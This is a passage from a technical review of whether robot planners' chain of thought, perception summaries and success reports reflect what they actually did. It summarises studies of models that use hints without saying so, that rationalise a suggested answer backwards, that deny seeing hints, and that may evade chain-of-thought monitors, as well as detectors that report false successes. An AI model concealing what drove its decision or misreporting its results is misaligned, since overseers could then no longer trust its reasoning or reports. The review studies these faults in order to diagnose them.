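| "You chose this answer before" | The planner's own earlier instruction | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A professor believes this answer" | The user's guess about which mug is dirty | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | A leftover label in a list of objects | 69.9% | 60.4% |
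| "The grading program expects this answer" | The rule that a success detector applies | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | None obvious | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second row has the widest gap. Nearly all of those chains of thought referred to the professor, but the judge found that only about half presented the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A planner's notes could likewise include "the user thinks the red mug is dirty" and then give an unrelated reason for choosing that mug.

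The first row is probably the most relevant to robots. Many planners keep their earlier instructions in memory, so their input at each new step includes something much like this hint. If the planner sends the arm to get the red mug again mainly because it did so last time, it may well write a different reason in its notes.

Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If planners behave the same way, their notes would mention harmful cues more often than helpful ones, which would still be useful to an investigator.

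### Contradictions on ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on questions without planted hints, which few robot users would include. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. They collected ten answers to each question. A model that answers "no" to both questions contradicts itself.

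One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In the paper's printed example, it reasoned correctly about the northern and southern hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, and in the printed example it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents. Either argument might pass on its own, and only by comparing them can a reader see that the model changed its standard to reach the same answer.

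Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04%, or two pairs. These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher omission rates in the hint experiments, because those cover only cases in which a known cue changed the answer, while these cover all pairs and only one kind of unfaithfulness.

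It is also unclear whether the models settled on an answer first and then argued for it. Reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then lead to the answer. However, Arcuschin and colleagues could partly detect the lean towards "yes" or "no" in the network's internal numbers before the reasoning began. An engineer can try reversed questions on a planner without looking inside the network, by asking in one run whether the red mug is easier to reach than the blue one and in another whether the blue one is easier to reach than the red one.

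### How a model adds 36 and 59

In a few simple cases, researchers have compared a model's explanation with its internal workings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method that identifies patterns of activity inside a network and traces how each contributes to the next. The researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

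The network used two paths at once. One estimated the total at around 92. The other computed the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Combining the two results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method does give the model's answer, which was correct, but the network had used a different one.

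Anthropic suggests that this happens because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add internally by practicing producing correct totals, which didn't require its method to match the explanation. The same could be true of a planner. Its training text included many sentences about putting dirty dishes in dishwashers, so it can give a sensible reason for choosing a mug regardless of how it made the choice.

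The researchers also caught the model writing unfaithful reasoning to fit a suggested answer. They gave it a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't work out, along with a proposed final answer. The model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented the value as the result of a calculation. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, which it could work out, its internal activity matched the steps it wrote.

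This kind of evidence is more direct than a hint experiment, but it is incomplete and slow to interpret. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. A planner's prompt may contain camera images and minutes of history.

### Reasoning that has to be written down

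*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes from results like these that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and lists autonomous systems among the areas that increasingly rely on such reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats the text more as a scratchpad than as an account of the reasoning. A model may use it to track intermediate results or work through a complicated plan, so the text can be informative even if it leaves some things out.

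Emmons, Jenner and colleagues developed the strongest version of this view in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A hint such as "the professor says B" needs no intermediate results, so the model can use it without mentioning it and then write an argument for B. If a hint takes several steps to decode, those steps should appear in the text.

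*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested this on 11 models from six families, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A typical complex hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct option as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is option C.

With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer, without mentioning the hint, more often than it would have chosen that answer anyway. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out how they decoded it. Dhoot and Hao note that some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them, which would also keep the excess low.

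Dhoot and Hao also found that no task required written steps for every model. They compared how often each model decoded a hint correctly with and without a chain of thought. Most models needed one to multiply numbers of several digits, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. All but two models could solve short elimination puzzles without one. In this experiment, models usually wrote out the decoding even when they didn't need to, and left it out in less than 30% of cases for every combination of model and task. Because writing it out was optional in those cases, Dhoot and Hao warn that the habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

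In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the argument itself. They gave language models a patient's details and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of being right without written reasoning, so it couldn't have settled on the answer first and justified it later. They then removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least a thousand new chains of thought to see how often the diagnosis was still right.

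The calculation is simple. Let *p₁* be the share of runs that reach the right diagnosis when the prompt includes the detail, and *p₀* the share when it doesn't. The detail must have influenced at least this fraction of the right diagnoses:

*R* = ( *p₁* − *p₀* ) / *p₁*

If a planner put a glass on the top rack in 60 of 100 runs when its prompt mentioned a child living in the house, and in 45 of 100 when it didn't, the mention influenced at least 15 of the 60 choices, or a quarter. In the thyroid cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of one 8-billion-parameter model's correct diagnoses, and a note about a query on the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model's written reasoning almost never used either detail.

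The unmentioned details mostly affected the answer by changing the model's written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had instead worked through the difficult part in writing and applied the detail silently at the end. They took reasoning the model had produced without the detail, cut it off where the answer had settled, and then added the detail. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine query.

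They say their results differ from those of Emmons and colleagues because a task can require written reasoning even when a particular factor doesn't. Decoding a complex hint takes several steps devoted to it, while a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps that are about something else. They expect a factor to appear in the written reasoning once the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it, but they haven't tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters.

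### Which robot plans need written steps?

Much of a household planner's work is choosing a familiar next step. Once the gripper holds a dirty mug and the dishwasher is open, choosing "put the red mug on the top rack" is about as easy as a task can be for a language model. The choice in line 2 of the kitchen log is almost as easy. In both cases the planner could choose the instruction before writing any reason. The stated reason may still be accurate, but the task isn't hard enough to give us grounds to expect that.

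A planner's stated reasoning is more likely to match how it chose the plan when the task takes a long sequence of moves. Suppose the robot needs a baking dish from the bottom of a stack of five, and the counter has room for only two items. The planner has to work out where each item goes and keep track of the space left after each move. If it can't do this in one pass, it has to write the intermediate positions in its notes, where a reader can check them against the final plan.

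Spatial constraints are harder to classify. A VLM might see at once that a pan is too wide for the rack and write nothing useful about how it knew. Fitting eight differently shaped dishes into the rack probably takes several written steps, at least for some models. The results on multiplication suggest that how hard a task looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a model needs written steps, and that the answer will change when the builders replace the planner with a newer model.

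Engineers can test how much their own planner relies on its written notes by giving it the same scenes twice, once letting it reason in writing first and once telling it to issue the instruction immediately, and comparing the plans. If the plans are equally good, the planner didn't need its notes. If they are much worse without the notes, the planner does some of its reasoning in them. Even then, the thyroid results mean that the notes could accurately record how the planner ordered the dishes and still omit that the user's age affected which dishes it moved.

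A robot may also use both kinds of planning in one task. It might work out the order of the five dishes once, using a long chain of thought, and then issue each instruction from the finished list. An investigator would then learn more from that initial chain of thought than from any reason the planner adds while issuing the instructions.

### How much of the reasoning reaches the log?

All of these findings concern the chain of thought, not the conclusion the planner sends on. Young compared the two and found, by a rough keyword count, that models mentioned a hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

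A short answer can omit its reasons without being deceptive, and an instruction such as "pick up the red mug by the handle" would be worse if it began with a paragraph of reasoning about dirt. An engineer who wants the reasons has to store the planner's notes as well, even though the notes have all the faults described above.

The engineer may not be able to get those notes in full, because several leading companies keep the raw chain of thought private and give developers a summary. If the planner runs on one of these companies' models, line 2 of the log might be such a summary, which can omit a factor that the original mentioned. A hint experiment on the raw text would then overstate how much a reader can learn from the robot's log.

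Reading only the end of a planner's reasoning may also miss why it chose the plan. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test in which individual reasoning steps were corrupted, and their influence on the answer vanished 70 to 85% of the way through the chain. If planners are similar, the sentences just before the instruction may influence it least, even though they look most like the reason for it.

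### Asking the robot afterwards

A user who finds the wrong mug in the dishwasher will probably ask the robot why it put the mug there. The planner writes its answer after the decision, so the decision can't have depended on that text. We therefore can't test the answer's faithfulness by cutting it short or inserting mistakes.

The information a model can use to explain its choice depends on the software. If a fresh copy of the model receives the log and the question, it can only infer a reason from the text. If the original session is still running, the model can in principle use internal states left over from the decision. The addition example shows that this access doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, because the researchers asked their question in the same conversation, right after the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that even denied seeing any hint,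 writing "I don't see any hints in this question" when a hint had changed their answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect introspection. It adds that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so a robot that has to justify every step may choose different steps from one that doesn't.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends these explanations by a different standard. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, with or without the model's explanation. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction, and the paper reports that explanations do help. By this standard, a robot's statement that it washes whatever looks dirty is useful if it helps the owner predict what the robot will do with a clean plate. The statement may still be wrong about the particular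 mug the owner asks about, because a rule that predicts most choices needn't be the cause of each one.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter test. It changes one factor in the prompt and records whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the factor. Faithful explanations mention the factor when it changed the decision and leave it out when it didn't, so the score is the correlation between decision changes and mentions over many cases. The test also penalises a planner that lists every object in the kitchen as a reason, which would do well on a test that penalised only omissions.

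Some robots can explain themselves more simply because engineers wrote their decision rules by hand. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) works with robots whose software stores explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and draws explanations from the same stored items that produced the action. When such a robot unexpectedly drives to the dishwasher, for example, it looks up the belief that triggered the movement (the dishwasher door is closed) and the step that will change that (opening the door).

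*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) does something similar for behaviour trees, which are branching sets of conditions and actions that a robot checks in a fixed order. Its method builds a causal model from the tree. When someone asks why the robot did one thing and not another, the method searches the model for changes that would have led to the other action. In the paper's comparison, this gave more correct explanations than a language-model approach, and did so faster. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of the field, also treats an internal model of causes and effects as the basis for a robot's explanations, including those that involve actions it could have taken but didn't.

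These methods can't read the causes out of a language-model planner, because no engineer wrote its rules. The nearest equivalent is to rerun the planner on its stored inputs, changed so that the red mug is clean. This takes several runs for each factor, and it works only if the robot kept the planner's full input, including the images. It also doesn't check whether the input was right. A robot can correctly report that it drove to the dishwasher because its input showed the door as closed, even if the door was open.

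## Do perception reports tell the planner what the sensors showed?

Line 1 of the kitchen log, the perception module's first report to the planner, summarizes a whole counter in 22 words. The report can be entirely true and still omit the information the planner most needed.

### What a true sentence leaves out

Suppose line 1 is accurate, but the camera image also showed that the red mug's handle pointed towards the wall, behind a kettle. The planner received only line 1, so it commanded the arm to pick up the mug by the handle. The arm couldn't reach the handle, closed on the rim instead and dropped the mug. The failure resulted from the handle's direction, which isn't recorded in the log.

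Line 1 omits the kettle and the direction of the handle. "The red mug has coffee in it" also doesn't show whether the perception module found coffee much more likely than a shadow or only slightly more likely. The line may also be out of date by the time the planner uses it.

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information such descriptions lose. Vision-language models described 657 images, and a text-only language model used the descriptions to answer 33,027 multiple-choice questions about the images. The researchers compared its accuracy with the vision-language models' accuracy when they saw the images. Accuracy dropped most on 200 images from robot recordings, first-person videos and indoor scans: by 13.8 percentage points for GPT-5, 15.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On shopping pages, the drop for the same models was 5 to 9 points. Some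 of the drop may come from the text-only model's errors in using the descriptions.

Those descriptions were typically hundreds of words long. When Yang and colleagues asked for very short ones, which averaged about as many words as line 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.4% on the robotics images, compared with 86.8% for its longest descriptions. But going from an average of 317 words to 471 raised scores by only about a third of a percentage point.

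Engineers can help a robot's perception module by telling it the task. Hu and colleagues instructed theirs to "focus only on task relevant objects" and on what the robot was doing. But the module then has to predict what will be relevant, and the kettle becomes relevant only once the planner has decided to use the handle.

### Text alone, or text with the image

Some planners have no access to the camera. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a simulated household robot. The planner is a language model that calls a tool to get a list of nearby objects and their locations. If the log stores all of this text, it contains all the information the planner had about that room, but not its assumptions about rooms in general. In the kitchen example, an investigator could be sure that the planner had no information about the kettle.

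Omissions can account for most of the remaining failures in such a system. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), whose own planner worked from a symbolic description of the scene, assigned each failed household task to its earliest cause. In the simulated household ALFWorld, 4.5% of tasks failed because the description was wrong or incomplete, for example because it lacked a required object. Only 1.0% failed after the robot had a usable description.

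A planner that also receives the image may have detected the kettle but not used that information, or may have failed to detect it. An investigator needs the stored image to start working out which happened.

The text and the image may also disagree. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that vision-language models usually followed the text in such cases, sometimes even when it was wrong, and called this "blind faith in text". Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a less dramatic explanation. They gave four fairly small models 2,765 questions on which a text and an image supported different answers, then blurred the image or replaced words in the text by degrees. The models' preferences moved smoothly towards whichever source was more reliable. In simplified notation, their formula is:

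*s* = *w₁* × *T* + *w₂* × *V* + *π*

*s* is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the text's answer over the image's. *T* and *V* are the evidence from the text and the image, *w₁* and *w₂* are the weights the model gives them, and *π* is its leaning before it receives either. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences on combinations of blur and garbled text that the researchers had not used to fit it.

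Suppose a planner reads in a description that the gripper is holding the mug, but the image suggests that it isn't. Let *T* be 3, or odds of about 20 to 1 that the gripper is holding the mug, and let *V* be −2, or about 7 to 1 against. If the model has no prior bias and gives the text a weight of 1 and the image a weight of 1.2, then *s* is 0.6, and the model follows the description 65% of the time. If poor light weakens the image evidence to −0.5, that rises to 92%. A planner that gives more weight to images can therefore still follow the text when the description is clearer than the image.

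### Four ways to describe a scene

Hu and colleagues tested whether descriptions help a planner that already has the image. They used a simulated two-armed robot and three groups of tasks: short ones such as putting a banana in a bowl, long ones that combined several such steps, and reasoning tasks such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each group had five tasks, with 200 trials per task. They changed what the planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received and kept the controller, memory and timing the same.

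| What the planner received | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Image and plain description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Image and description based on object boxes | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| Image and description based on contact data | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |

For the third row, a vision-language model drew a box around each object, then used the coordinates to write its description. For the fourth, the simulator supplied the facts about which objects were touching.

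The box-based descriptions raised success by 9 points on long tasks and 6 on short ones compared with the image alone, but not on reasoning tasks. Everything in them was already in the image, so the planner must have used the text even though it had the picture. It seems to have used the plain descriptions too, since they lowered success on reasoning tasks by 6 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that vision-language models tend to neglect images as tasks get harder.

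The contact data gave the largest gains, but those gains are weaker evidence about how the planner divides its attention, because this text may have helped by adding new facts. A camera often can't show whether a gripper is touching a mug. The smaller differences are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's tables list both 52.4% and 58.2% on long tasks for what appears to be the same standard setup.

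None of this shows that the planner relied only on the text, or that the text explains any particular instruction. Hu and colleagues didn't run a replacement test, which would have given the planner a false description alongside the true image.

### Image cues that the reasoning doesn't mention

A planner that can see the image may also respond to features that appear in neither the description nor its own notes. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested this with 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. Some versions had cues in the text, such as a hint or an asterisk beside one answer. Others had cues in the image, such as a hint written across the picture, a thicker box around one object, or a change in which object was on the left.

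Each cue pointed to the right answer in one version of a question and to the wrong answer in another. The researchers took cases where the model got the first version right and the second wrong, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the written reasoning gave the cue as a reason. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mentioned cues far more often than the others, which almost never did. But even the models trained this way mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right.

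The researchers also tested 12 models on ordinary photographs. When judging whether a bird was a waterbird or a land bird, the models cited the background in 41% to 94% of their explanations, depending on the model. When judging whether a celebrity had blond hair, 11 models never gave the person's gender as a reason, and the twelfth did so 1% of the time. But most models were more accurate on blond women and on men who weren't blond, the more common combinations in the data. The gap was often only a few points, so gender probably changed few of the answers, and the experiment couldn't identify which ones.

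Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention cues that seem reasonable to rely on. If so, a kitchen planner might write that a mug is probably dirty because it is next to the sink, but not that it chose the mug because it was on the left. They also found reasoning that supported the right answer and then abruptly switched to the wrong one. A reader could take such a switch as a sign that something unmentioned had influenced the model, but these switches were less common with image cues.

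### How often are success reports wrong?

Reports such as "The gripper is holding the red mug" matter more than most descriptions because they prompt the planner to move on. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could identify successes and failures in recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. Models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures identified correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. On assembly tasks that required close contact between parts, no model exceeded 60%.

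The models judged outcomes well when they could tell from which object had moved, and poorly when the outcome depended on contact. In one case, the grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. Google's Gemma 4 received all three views and reported success. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. Navasardyan and colleagues say the models generally tend to report success when the evidence is unclear, though they base this on an informal reading of one model's reasoning. That model wrote more on average when it was wrong, so more reasoning didn't seem to help.

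Specialised detectors can do much better on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy for its detector on new attempts by the same type of robot arm it was trained on. On robots and laboratories absent from its training data, the detector ranked a random success above a random failure 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the general-purpose model it came from. Hansen and Xu call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics. Their Gemini Robotics ER 2 judges success from video instead of still images. It placed frames in the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time.

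Small error rates add up over a long task. On its own test data, the specialised detector in *Guardian* (2025) correctly identified 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones. If a robot succeeds at 80% of its steps, this detector would wrongly report success on about 5% of all steps. Ten independent steps would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one false success report.

Hu and colleagues tested how such errors affect a robot. They replaced their fixed timer with a success detector with access to the simulator's internal data, which raised success from 52.4% to 57.4% on long tasks and from 72.6% to 80.9% on reasoning tasks. Then they made 10%, 30% or 50% of the detector's answers wrong at random. A 10% error rate did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success reduced performance drastically, while false reports of failure had a moderate effect.

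The difference makes sense because after a false report of failure, the arm carries on and the next check will probably be right, whereas after a false report of success, the planner moves to the next step. Errors from real detectors may do more damage than these random ones, since a detector that misreads one view of the gripper is likely to misread the next, nearly identical view. The planner in this experiment also had accurate contact data, which may have helped it notice failed steps.

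### How a false report spreads

Suppose line 4 of the kitchen log is false, and the gripper closed beside the red mug without holding it. Line 5, "Put the red mug on the top rack", is still the right instruction given line 4. The arm knocks the mug off the counter on its way to the dishwasher, and line 6 correctly reports that the mug is on the floor. The planner's explanation, "The mug slipped because the handle was wet", is a sensible guess given that line 4 reported the mug in the gripper.

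Someone reading this log would probably start with the wet handle or the instruction in line 5. Both follow sensibly from line 4, which contains the mistake but looks like an ordinary success report. To find the error, the reader would have to compare line 4 with the camera image or the gripper's sensor data from 6.0 seconds.

A robot's mistake can go undetected until much later. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) describes a household robot that put a book in the wrong place without detecting the error. The inconsistency emerged only when the robot tried to pick up a second book, and the part of its software that checks its work couldn't recover. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which a model treats approaching a target or issuing a command as achieving the result. In one test, a robot's gripper came within 2.8 millimetres of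 its target position above a ball, but four later checks showed that it wasn't holding the ball.

A false report can stay in a robot's memory after the task ends. Shaji and colleagues tested a robot that wrote a report at the end of each task, including whether it had succeeded, and stored the report for use in later tasks. With DeepSeek V3.1 as the planner, the robot reported success on all 306 attempts to swap two objects, although about 75 had failed. Another planner, Qwen3 Coder, did slightly worse on the same task as its stored reports accumulated. Shaji and colleagues suspect that false success reports caused this, but the effect of memory varied too much between models and tasks for them to be sure.

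## Does the controller act on the message it receives?

The arm may do what it would have done without an instruction, even when the planner works from a true description, chooses for the reason it gives and sends a sensible instruction. The experiments in this section change instructions that reach the controller from outside. Text that a controller writes for itself before moving needs separate tests.

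### Blank instructions and swapped objects

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten controllers trained on LIBERO by changing one feature of the tasks at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered success by about 25 percentage points on average, the second smallest loss among the seven types of change. The loss may have been relatively small because the controllers understood the new wording, or because they hardly used the instruction at all.

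Fei and colleagues tested this by giving the controllers an empty instruction. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on a set of tasks called Object, in which the arm puts a grocery item in a basket. When they changed the instruction to name a different item in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, for example, the arm picked up the alphabet soup, the item named in the original instruction for that scene. They concluded that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely".

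Fang and colleagues also removed the instructions and found that the effect depended heavily on the controller and the tasks, so "completely" was too strong. The table gives success rates with the instructions, then without them.

| Controller | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% → 83.2% | 98.4% → 98.2% | 97.9% → 10.0% | 94.5% → 85.0% |
| π0 | 96.8% → 28.0% | 98.8% → 26.8% | 95.8% → 3.4% | 85.2% → 15.6% |
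| π0.5 | 98.8% → 68.2% | 98.2% → 56.6% | 98.0% → 10.2% | 92.4% → 71.6% |

All three controllers failed most of the Goal tasks when given no instruction. These tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't show whether the controller should open the drawer or turn on the stove. In the other sets, the layout usually shows which task to do.

The two studies disagree about OpenVLA-OFT, since Fei and colleagues reported a significant drop only on the Long tasks. Dong, Han and colleagues' *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) supports the finding about Goal. They translated the instructions into nine languages, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on Goal fell from 97.9% to between 6.4% and 15.2%. On Object, it still succeeded 97.6% of the time in French and 97.8% in Spanish.

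Dong and colleagues also compared the controllers' internal states under English and translated instructions at each step of a task. The differences were concentrated at certain steps, and these steps were largely the same across languages. An instruction that applies for several seconds, like line 3 of the kitchen log, may therefore affect only part of the movement.

Fang and colleagues then gave the controllers new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5's gripper touched the named object in 30.8% of attempts and the object from the original task in 65.6%. When they removed the original object from one group of scenes and repeated the test, the average rate of touching the named object across three controllers rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. Some of that rise may have occurred because there was one fewer object to reach for. The rest suggests that the instructions had some influence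 all along, but that the familiar object usually had more.

### Four controllers, one changed word

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct version of this test on π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are trained to predict future images as well as movements. In a typical case, they changed the instruction from "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". In simulation, the training data included every object named in the instructions.

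| Setting | Controller | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
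| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

Clumsiness doesn't explain these results. The arms usually completed a task competently, but it was the task that nobody had asked for.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter score in *ManipScope*. They replayed each starting scene once for every object the arm could take, naming a different object each time, and counted the scene as a pass only if the arm took the named object every time. Random choices would pass 16% of scenes. Ten controllers passed 3.9% of 1,000 scenes. The controllers did worse than chance because a controller that always takes the same object can't pass, while random choices sometimes match all the named objects by luck.

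An agent built on GPT-6 passed 88% of the scenes, so the requests were clear and feasible. The controllers also failed this way on tasks taken unchanged from their training, so unfamiliar scenes can't be the whole explanation. But two controllers trained on the same demonstrations did follow instructions about colour, so the training data didn't make the failure inevitable.

### Why a readable trace doesn't prove use

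Jiang and colleagues found that the words of an instruction do reach the part of the network that moves the arm. When they replaced whole instructions with sentences assembled from random words, such as "The pizza fell off the volcano and landed on the trophy", success on the Goal tasks fell from 98.0% to 11.7% for π0.5 and from 97.5% to 4.0% for GR00T N1.7.

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probes identified the object named in the current instruction with almost perfect accuracy. So when the instruction was to take the milk and the arm took the ketchup, the network still contained the information that the instruction had named the milk.

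A toy controller shows how this can happen. Suppose its internal state has two numbers. The number *s* is 1 in a scene where training always involved the ketchup. The number *m* is 1 if the instruction names the ketchup and −1 if it names the milk. The arm takes the ketchup whenever this sum is positive:

10*s* + *m*

In the ketchup scene, the sum is 11 when the instruction is "ketchup" and 9 when it is "milk", but the arm takes the ketchup both times. A probe that reads *m* will identify the instruction perfectly, and the output changes slightly, but the choice of object stays the same. To find out whether the controller uses *m* to choose, someone has to change *m* and see which object the arm takes.

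The real probes are weaker evidence that the controller uses the instruction than their accuracy suggests. Jiang and colleagues took the numbers they probed from the network positions that process the instruction's words, where some copy of those words is likely to remain whatever the arm does. They also found that changing the instruction altered the movements predicted at intermediate layers. As they point out, this measures only how far the prediction moved, not whether it moved towards the requested object.

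They then used attention weights to estimate how much the instruction contributed to the part of the network that produces movements. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% in LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. This share is a poor guide to whether the model follows the instruction, because π0.5 reached for the requested object about equally rarely in both settings.

Training on specific scenes may be part of the cause. Before this training, π0.5's internal states for a given object resembled each other across scenes. Afterwards, states in the middle layers resembled each other when they came from the same scene, whichever object the instruction named. Jiang and colleagues say this fits the arm's behaviour but doesn't establish its cause.

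A method from Fang and colleagues comes closer to a causal test. They run the controller with the instruction and also get a prediction that uses only the image. They then exaggerate the difference between the two:

*a* = *a*(image only) + *ω* × [ *a*(image and instruction) − *a*(image only) ]

With *ω* = 1, the controller behaves as usual. In the toy case, the image alone gives 10 and adding the instruction "milk" gives 9, a difference of −1. Setting *ω* to 11 multiplies that difference by 11, so the result is 10 + 11 × (−1) = −1, and the arm takes the milk. When Fang and colleagues applied the method to π0.5, using a separate model for the image-only prediction, the gripper touched the named object in 46.3% of attempts, up from 30.8%. This suggests that the instruction had often shifted the movement in the right direction, but too weakly. The method didn't solve the problem, because the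 gripper still touched the original object in 52.2% of attempts.

### Which words change the movement?

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used activation patching to test different kinds of words on two controllers, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran the controller with the original instruction and again with an altered one, then copied the internal numbers at one layer from the original run into the altered run. If the copying changes how well the predicted movement matches a recorded demonstration, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

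Deleting the instruction or reversing a direction, such as changing "the left plate" to "the right plate", had a strong effect. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. In GR00T N1.7, it had about as much effect as replacing a noun with a synonym.

The results for π0.5 are less certain. Wulff and Cangelosi used a faster approximation of patching for much of their analysis, and it agreed closely with the full method for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a large effect shows that "right" changed the movement but not whether the arm went right.

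The finding about absent objects matches what Jiang and colleagues saw when they put random nouns into the instructions for the Long tasks. π0.5 succeeded 92.4% of the time with the correct nouns and 94.2% with the random ones. If a kitchen planner mistakenly wrote "pick up the green jug" when there was no jug, a controller like this might smoothly pick up the red mug, as it usually does in that kitchen, and nothing in the movement would suggest that the instruction made no sense.

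Small changes in wording can affect a robot's success far more than changes in meaning. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in 100% of attempts when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate on another task by 56 percentage points. For the older π0, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

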